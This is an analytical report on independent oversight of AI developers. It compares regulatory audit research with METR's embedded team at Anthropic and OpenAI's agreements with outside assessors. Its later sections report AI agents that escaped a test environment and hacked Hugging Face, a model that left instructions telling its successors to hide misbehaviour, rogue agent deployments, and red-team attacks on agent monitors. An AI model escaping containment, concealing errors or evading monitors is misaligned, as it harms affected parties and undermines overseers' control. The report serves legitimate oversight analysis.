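The Little Rock office lost nearly everyone who did its main job. A more common problem is a checker that keeps its staff but has too much work. *The Impact of SEC Case Backlog on Investigations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports that enforcement actions by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, had declined significantly, and that SEC officials often said they were too busy to pursue all potential misconduct.

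Bonsall, Holzman and Miller (2024), in *Wearing out the Watchdog*, tested that explanation with a comprehensive set of investigations by the SEC's enforcement offices. They measured how busy an office was by its backlog of open cases. The larger the backlog, the less likely the office was to investigate a company that had restated its accounts, which means correcting figures already given to investors. In the 2019 version, they reported a material drop in new investigations after several common kinds of warning event.

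A restatement is public, so the SEC can learn of it without inspecting anyone. But such a warning helps only if staff have time to respond, and these results suggest that staff in busy offices often don't.

The New York Law Journal's *The Importance of Private Securities Litigation* reports that backlog at busy offices did the most damage to the cases with the largest shareholder losses, which is more worrying than if those offices had dropped only minor cases. The article comes from a law firm with an interest in private lawsuits, so the firm had a reason to stress this result. The finding is still plausible, because large cases probably need more staff for longer, and an overloaded office may find it easier to fit in several small ones.

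Investigations also occupy staff for a long time. An official SEC review found that the average time from opening an investigation to the first enforcement action was 24.1 months in fiscal year 2016 and 22.8 months in 2021. A wave of cases in one year can therefore still occupy investigators in the next. The slight improvement is little evidence of a smaller backlog, because the average covers only investigations that ended in enforcement action. An office might also lower its average by declining to open its hardest cases.

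In one respect, the SEC study isolates the effect of capacity better than the savings-bank study, since the agency kept its legal powers and experience when an office got busy. But backlogs do not arise at random. Poor managers may cause a backlog and might also miss new cases for other reasons, in which case the study would overstate the effect of backlog. Or an office may have a backlog because fraud is common in its region. New warnings there would then deserve more attention than usual, and the study would understate the effect.

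The most relevant feature of the study for AI is that a company's chance of being investigated depended on cases unrelated to it. When an evaluator serves several developers, its scrutiny of each one similarly depends on its work for the others.

### Auditors paid by the factories they audit

More staff would not help if auditors did not want to report what they found. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studies this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must submit an environmental audit every year. Under the usual system, each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures water and air pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

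The system's written rules were strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could keep the same client for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports and close factories that filed no report.

But the prices suggested that many auditors were not doing proper audits. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use, so it barely reviewed them. Factory owners asked a court to abolish the audits because the regulator never followed up on them.

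With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to a reformed system. For those factories, they changed four things:

- A lottery decided which auditor each factory had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
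- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to factories under the usual system, without telling the auditors, to compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements at the same sites. For particulates, a kind of air pollution, the auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories were over the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59 per cent were.

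The auditors' numbers also clustered suspiciously just under the limit:

| Particulate readings at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeated readings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the colleges' readings did not. If factories had been cleaning up just enough to comply, both sets would have clustered there, so the auditors must have been inventing many of their figures. A reading just under the limit cleared the factory and, unlike a very low one, attracted little attention.

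Under the usual system, about 29 per cent of readings across all pollutants falsely showed compliance. The reforms cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, but the table shows that some clustering remained.

Duflo and colleagues tested whether the reforms had simply attracted better auditors by looking at audit firms that worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed system. They could measure pollution properly all along, and whether they did depended on who hired them, what they earned and who checked their work.

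Factories under the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not significant. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, and the evidence for it became weaker.

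The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator's penalties explain why. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its power or water in over 70 per cent of cases. Factories less than 50 per cent over the limit faced such measures less than 10 per cent of the time. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from a truthful report. The experiment varied how honestly auditors reported, but the effect on pollution also depended on the regulator's penalties.

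Because the four reforms were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed, but there are clues about two of them. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began, although other changes at the start of the second year could have contributed. Auditors also reported more accurately at factories under the usual system if another of their clients under that system had recently had a repeat visit. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms support each other. A lottery alone would do little if the fee didn't cover the work, and a higher fee alone would let auditors keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers.

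The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves. A permanent scheme would need another source, and over time the colleges might collude with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300, but they warn that these numbers rest on strong assumptions.

### Doubling the number of inspections

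The same researchers ran a second experiment to test whether more visits from the Gujarat regulator's own inspectors would reduce pollution. They doubled the inspection rate for some factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*.

Factories in the programme were more than twice as likely to be inspected, and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But according to the 2014 version of the paper by Duflo and colleagues, the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters. Since the regulator reserved most of its costly penalties for extreme polluters, most of the extra inspections led to no serious penalty. Duflo and colleagues also estimated that an average inspection under the programme cost a factory about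 half as much as an ordinary one.

The regulator had been choosing its visits quite well before the experiment. Half the factories received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to pollute the most might receive ten. In simulations based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues found that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate relies on a model of how the regulator and factories behave, so it is less certain than the weak effect of the extra visits, which the researchers observed directly.

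The relevant condition here is targeting. The regulator made more visits, with the same access to factories and the same penalties, but the additional visits were to places where there was little to find.

Random audits did best in the inspection games, but those games treated all companies as equally tempted to break the rules. An inspector who knows which factories are probably dirty should visit them more often, and can still keep the dates unpredictable. Even with poor information, the regulator could do better than random selection, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

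### How far the results carry over to AI

The direction of the savings-bank result carries over to AI companies more easily than its size. The result required only that the banks knew nobody was watching and could gain from taking more risk. An AI company will usually know whether its evaluators are present and how many there are. Like the savings banks after deregulation, it is also moving into activities that its own managers don't fully understand. The size of the effect may differ because savings banks and AI companies differ in what they could gain, and because an insurance fund bore much of the loss from the banks' gambles.

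All four studies also concern checks backed by law. In a typical year, about 30 per cent of the eligible factories in Gujarat still filed no audit report, either because they claimed to be exempt or because they risked the penalty. A voluntary AI arrangement is weaker, because a company that stops cooperating may not be breaking any law.

There are also very few leading AI companies. Kandrac and Schlusche could compare about 170 savings banks with many more elsewhere, so no single bank could affect the result much. If one of five AI developers lost its evaluators and then had an accident, nobody could tell from the numbers whether losing the evaluators had caused it.

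Assigning auditors by lottery also works less well when there are few of them. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms. If a factory drew one at random each year, it would have about a 7 per cent chance of drawing this year's auditor again at least once in the next three years. With only four qualified AI evaluators, that chance would be 58 per cent. The lottery would still stop a company from hiring the most lenient evaluator, but the evaluator would expect to be assigned to the company again, so it would still have a reason to go easy on it.

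Yearly rotation would also waste time if evaluators needed months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues accept that longer assignments may suit complex fields such as financial auditing. They expect reputation to matter more where there are few auditors, because each has more to lose from a scandal. But they add that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States have not reliably produced honest reports without regulatory oversight.

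The lack of a settled standard is a bigger obstacle. The repeated readings in Gujarat worked because two teams could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney, with the same method, and compare the result with a legal limit. Two competent evaluators can disagree about whether an AI model would deceive its users without either being careless or dishonest. Paying them to agree could make matters worse, because each would earn more by guessing what the other would say.

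Some safety promises are much closer to a pollution reading because they concern questions of fact, such as whether a company ran a promised test before release, gave its evaluators the agreed documents, or fixed a fault by the date it announced. A second team could check the first team's answers, and the Gujarat evidence applies to these promises fairly directly. It applies much less to a general judgement that a model is safe.

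Even factual findings are hard to recheck if what was audited has since changed. In Gujarat, half of the repeat visits under the reformed system took place within ten days of the audit, when the same chimney was still there to measure. An AI company may have altered the model or its safeguards by then, so a second team would need the same version and settings. However, pollution auditors can't re-measure smoke that has dispersed, while an AI company can keep the transcripts of a test for a second team to read a year later.

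Change also makes a checker's knowledge of where to look outdated. Bank supervisors have a long record of failures to learn from, and *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) finds that supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy. Nobody has a comparable record of failed AI safeguards, and lessons from one generation of models may not fit the next. Extra evaluators might therefore achieve less at first than the extra supervisors did in Dallas. Their early work could look more like the random inspections in Gujarat, which led to many more visits and citations but found no more of the worst problems.

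## METR's team inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, about a month after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as part of another research nonprofit and became independent in late 2023. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

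In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered audits, and that it had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight or accountability. Its new position at Anthropic is much closer to an auditor's, and readers will probably treat its reports as audits whatever METR calls them.

### What METR can see and publish

Reuters reported that the six METR researchers have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story. This sharing could matter as much as access to systems, because documents contain only what someone chose to write down, and evaluators often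 need to talk to employees to learn which documents to ask for.

Reuters lists three kinds of information that stay off limits to METR: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the neural network). An earlier, shorter Reuters story, carried by CNA as *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, says Anthropic can redact METR's reports in roughly the same three areas. Redaction is the weaker restriction, because METR can still consider information it has seen but can't publish when it forms its judgement. Anthropic may intend both restrictions, with redaction protecting secrets that METR comes across by accident.

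Two of the exclusions could hinder an investigation. If someone misuses Claude, much of the evidence is likely to be in a customer's data. Lawyers also tend to get involved quickly after a serious incident, so some of the frankest internal discussion may be privileged. Nothing suggests that Anthropic wants to use the exclusions to hide anything, but METR would find it hard to tell if it did.

METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, and Anthropic can't veto its findings. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly disagree with them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

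Only METR has access this deep so far. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluator:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions | None |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier | METR |

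SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Anthropic is also working out terms with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and these were still at an early stage in October.

Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. A trial period makes some sense, since a new evaluator may misunderstand what it sees or leak it. But an evaluator that hopes for promotion has a reason to please the company. And if a first-tier evaluator publishes only favorable reports, readers can't know whether Anthropic refused to approve a critical one.

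The day before the announcement, METR published its own proposal for such arrangements, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. METR's right to contest redactions partly meets these requests. Press accounts of the October terms mention neither private interviews nor a deadline for publication, and both could be important. If Anthropic took three months to check a report for secrets, it might release a successor to the model before the report came out.

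### Bargaining over secrets

Reuters' sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control ten days before the announcement. Both companies disputed that account. The sources also said the companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

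The fear is reasonable. On 31 August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either incident. But an organisation whose staff can read a leading developer's internal documents is a much more attractive target than one that only tests public models.

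Observers would make employees much less candid, though. An employee who thinks managers rushed a safety test is unlikely to tell METR so in front of a colleague, which is presumably why METR asked for private interviews.

Reuters also saw a contract with language that AI companies already use with some evaluators, which can bar them from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential, so such a clause lets the company veto publication unless another clause limits it. The October terms reportedly include such a limit.

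By 8 October, Anthropic had become more open in its talks with some evaluators. No participant has explained why. In September, evaluators had published a letter setting out their minimum conditions, which were control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter may have helped, and so may Amodei's public pledge, since announcing terms that plainly contradicted the pledge would have embarrassed Anthropic.

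### What METR had already found at Anthropic

METR had already worked with Anthropic for more than three years when the six arrived. In October 2025, it reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its own models would sabotage its work. For the review, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. In March 2026, it reviewed a second sabotage report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6. The same month, it published the results of a test in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The employee found several new vulnerabilities.

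METR was most critical in May. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had assessed the danger that AI would automate AI research, which could make models improve faster than anyone could make them safe. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how employees used the company's models, which METR thought showed little about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger survey with better questions, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

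METR's more fundamental criticism was that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do the research alone.

That review depended heavily on what Anthropic had chosen to include. The risk report drew on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see, and METR said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. An auditor that only reviews a company's own report can show that an argument is weak, but it needs to collect its own evidence to find out what is happening.

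METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but could not make them robust enough to survive serious attempts to shut them down. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months.

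### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was already accelerating Anthropic's research, a question it had raised in May. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish stressed in the post that ETV Bharat reproduced that this work had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. The investigation therefore shows what METR can do with deep access, but it is not the six-person team's first product.

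METR had extensive access. According to passages of the report quoted by thezvi, it saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews and in a few cases declined to provide relevant information. Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in the question spent a lot of time helping METR with data and analysis. Their help made the work possible, but it also meant that METR relied on the company's own experts to understand much of what it saw.

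METR's main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into a single number. METR compared how fast this number had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before then. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. That range would mean Anthropic had made between nearly 16 months and three years of progress at the old rate in the past year. It is wider than the statistical range because the index itself may be an inaccurate measure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's reasons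 for thinking the estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

Working out the cause was harder. METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in Anthropic's training compute. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. If the contributions simply add up, Anthropic without AI's help would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate instead of twice the old rate.

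Employees gave much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered quickly, and employees working 12 times as fast would not make the company 12 times as fast, because some work waits for experiments, computers or other people. METR had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a survey, but by November it could compare a similar survey with better evidence.

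Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times in the documentation for a recent model, Haiku 5.5. METR's access led to a higher figure because it could include unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. The internal models made that argument much harder to defend.

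The result also went against what METR's researchers had expected. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, who is now on METR's technical staff, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so it is hard to accuse METR of finding what it set out to find. However, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the team did not fully agree among themselves.

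METR found no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This may be the report's most alarming finding, and it is also the least certain. METR said it was not confident in this assessment, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### Evidence that readers cannot see

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of the bottlenecks. Readers can see METR's conclusions and a simplified case for them, but they can't judge the full case. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than it should on a question this important.

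Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions. McCandlish argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would make the danger worse. He is probably right, and it would be perverse for METR to warn about a dangerous acceleration while showing others how to achieve it. But Anthropic could give the same reason for removing almost any technical detail about how it makes models better, and outsiders can't judge a redaction without seeing what it covers.

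According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's summary, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the key evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers could therefore see METR's warning, but the redactions kept them from testing it.

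METR has now worked with Anthropic under three different sets of rules in a single year:

| | Frontier Risk Report | Acceleration study | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic can remove | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information | Narrowly defined categories |
| What METR can tell readers | Which redactions it considers highly relevant to its conclusions | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depend on it | That it disagrees with a redaction, and why |
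| Company's say over publication | Approves which non-public information METR uses, but not the report | No control over METR's overall conclusions | No veto over findings |

The October terms are clearly the best of the three for readers, at least on paper, but much depends on how narrow the narrow categories turn out to be. Reports of the terms give customer data, legal advice and model architecture as examples. If these were the only categories, Anthropic would have had to leave in much of what it removed from the acceleration study, because only some records of training efficiency would fall under any of them. But the list may be longer, and given how firmly McCandlish defended the redactions, it is hard to believe that Anthropic has given up the right to make similar ones. The first substantial report from the embedded team should settle this.

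The acceleration study is also a weak test of how Anthropic handles bad news. The company was preparing to go public later in November, in what could be the largest offering ever. An investor could easily see "twice as fast" as a reason to buy, but wouldn't see one in a report that Anthropic had skipped a promised safeguard.

### Six people, and METR's other work

METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy staff. If all six people at Anthropic are technical, nearly a quarter of METR's technical staff are at one company.

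The proposed ban on working at two developers at once would make this constraint much tighter. If METR accepted it and sent six people to each of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report, it would need 24 of its 25 technical staff, leaving one person for all its other research. But the ban would also help, because the six people at Anthropic would stay at Anthropic when something went wrong at OpenAI.

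Money is no longer METR's main problem. In October 2024, METR announced about $17 million in support through a philanthropic programme (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). A year later, it said that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 (*November 2025 progress report*, 2025). It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026 (METR, *Updates*). At $5 million each, that would pay for 14 lines of work for a year, although donors may spread their commitments over several years.

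In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder called growing her team the central constraint on METR's research and its monitoring of the industry. METR needs people who understand the latest safety research, and the companies it assesses can pay them enormous salaries. With more money METR can make better offers, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new researchers from leading doctoral programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. New staff still need time to learn the work, and experienced staff have to teach them.

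Meanwhile, METR has other commitments. Between August and 5 November 2026, it published at least the following, besides notes on its own funding and security:

| For or about | Work published |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release; reviews of two sections of the August risk report; the acceleration study |
| OpenAI | Investigation of the Hugging Face incident, with Redwood Research; test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, also with a Redwood employee |
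| US Senate | Written testimony on incidents involving AI agents |
| AI developers in general | Proposal on terms for embedded evaluators |
| General readers | Article on how AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour |

METR also advises the European Union's AI Office under contract, and it tentatively plans to repeat the Frontier Risk Report in late 2026. The table counts publications, which is a poor measure of effort. One METR employee and one from Redwood did the monitoring test at OpenAI in three weeks, while the acceleration study took 11 weeks. The absence of Google and Meta from the table doesn't show that METR was too busy for them, since METR has not said so and needs a company's permission to examine its internal systems.

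The six have a lot to review at Anthropic. The August risk report alone runs to 186 pages, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and the team's job under Amodei's pledge also includes incidents, safety practices and the training of new models. The acceleration study gives a rough idea of how much work six people might get done. If every question of that depth took the whole team 11 weeks, it could answer between four and five a year. If three pairs could each do the same work in the same time, the team could answer 14. Neither number is large for a company that trains several new models a year and changes its safeguards with them.

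The workload is also growing. Krell, the security specialist who objected that six people can't audit a leading AI developer, told Global Security Mag that the real test is whether the number of embedded staff rises as models become more capable. METR's own result supports him. If the amount to review grows in step with Anthropic's progress, METR would now need 12 people to match the coverage six would have given a year ago. METR can use AI to read faster, as Anthropic does, but it also has to check the AI's work.

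The March test shows that even a small team can find serious problems. One person with the right skills needed only three weeks to find several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. This matches Krell's experience that two auditors in a large organisation find real problems in the places they have time to reach. He thinks it is a mistake to draw conclusions about the rest. Readers should therefore take the faults METR reports seriously, but if it reports nothing about some part of Anthropic, they should first ask whether anyone looked there. METR could make this much easier by publishing a list of what it did not examine.

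### Independence, and who can end the arrangement

In Gujarat, auditors wrote false reports when factories chose and paid them. METR avoids the payment half of this problem. It says it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its donors include foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR's *Featured Research* discloses that METR does accept significant amounts of free model use from the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers who test models all day would miss this free use, but it is far less than a fee that pays their wages.

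The October terms address only half of the problem. They restrict what Anthropic can do to METR's reports, but Anthropic chose METR and can still decide who writes the reports.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had also attacked some people at METR for their closeness to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and whose members have long worried about AI. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

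Such ties would be difficult to avoid altogether because the field is small, and someone who has worked at Anthropic probably knows better than most where to look for trouble. METR says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses any that remain in the relevant reports. Moves from METR to Anthropic may be a bigger worry, because an evaluator who could earn much more at Anthropic next year has a personal reason not to make enemies there. METR's donors and the October terms can do little about that incentive.

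METR acknowledged in the Frontier Risk Report that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for pushing back on redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also let each company leave the pilot without readers finding out, provided the company had not yet approved any of its information for publication. One reader commented underneath that METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation.

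Anthropic can't end the arrangement so quietly now, because it has announced the team's size and access, and journalists would ask why if METR's staff had to leave. Nolan reported that the arrangement was meant to be permanent, but this is only Anthropic's promise, and no law requires it to keep the team. Press accounts of the terms mention no minimum period and no penalty for ending them. METR's access could also decline gradually, which would be much harder to notice than an expulsion. Anthropic's staff might answer questions more slowly or hold important meetings without METR. METR's proposal to let evaluators disclose limits on their access is meant for cases like this, and the contract should include it.

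METR cannot make Anthropic do anything, so its findings matter only if someone acts on them. The acceleration study was an early test of whether anyone would. "Dramatic acceleration" of research is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher describing her colleagues' work, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed that threshold already. McCandlish replied on the day of publication that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy, along with new safety and security measures, but he did not announce a slowdown.

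That is a reasonable first response, but it leaves Anthropic to decide whether it has crossed its own threshold, using evidence it removed from the public report. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi wants lawmakers to use that power to obtain METR's full report. They could then read the removed material without revealing Anthropic's methods to its rivals.

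## OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors

OpenAI's best-known outside check of 2026 began after a security breach. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages, and some 700 of them joined the attack.

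### The Hugging Face investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, arrived at OpenAI on 29 July to work out what the agents had done and why. METR took no payment, as usual, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) discloses about $400,000 worth of free model use for analysing the data.

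OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, with unedited chains of thought, and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so OpenAI might have left out something relevant, even by accident. For the first two visits, OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, a method that could miss agents that had helped in less obvious ways. Once the investigators had the larger set, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board. Any auditor who depends on a company for data could use a similar check.

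OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and kept breaking into its systems after 13 July, but the investigators examined neither. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs.

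This left the investigators unable to say whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced agents that would do this, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The team could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

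The team's capacity was also limited. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so the team had AI agents do much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents made mistakes and often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically. They could not rule out that the agents had lied to them.

METR had wanted more than this. It thinks outside experts should be able to run the models involved in a serious incident and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In a comment on the forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one reader accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators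 to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after an American plane crash.

The criticism of the terms is fair, although OpenAI invited the team back twice when it could have stopped after two days. This made the report much better, but it also means the quality of the check depended on OpenAI's goodwill when the company had plenty of reasons to want the matter closed.

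Over the same weeks, OpenAI tried a closer arrangement, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to attack its system for monitoring agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and the public a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

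### What the four assessors will do

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside testers had been evaluating early versions of the company's models before release since GPT-4. The new assessors will look mainly at models during training and models that OpenAI uses internally.

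| Assessor | Question | Team and duration | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards detect it? | Six people, four months | The public, in two reports, after redactions |
| METR | What misbehaviour have OpenAI's tests and monitors missed in its largest reinforcement learning run? | Not reported | The public, after redactions |
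| Transluce | Are OpenAI's own alignment tests good enough, and do they cover enough? | Six weeks; team not reported | The public, except results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What is going on inside models as they train, and how can OpenAI fix it? | Not reported | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who use them, has published the most detailed terms. It will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. These claims depend on each other. For example, finding no attempts inside OpenAI would mean much less if nobody could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

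OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo had already assessed that model for deception and sabotage in July, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. Tests of a finished model can show that it hides its errors, but with the training data, rewards and intermediate versions that OpenAI has now promised, Apollo might find out when such behaviour began and what had rewarded it.

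Apollo will also have far more time than the Hugging Face team. Six people working for four months would put in roughly 520 working days, compared with 18 days on site for the three investigators in the summer.

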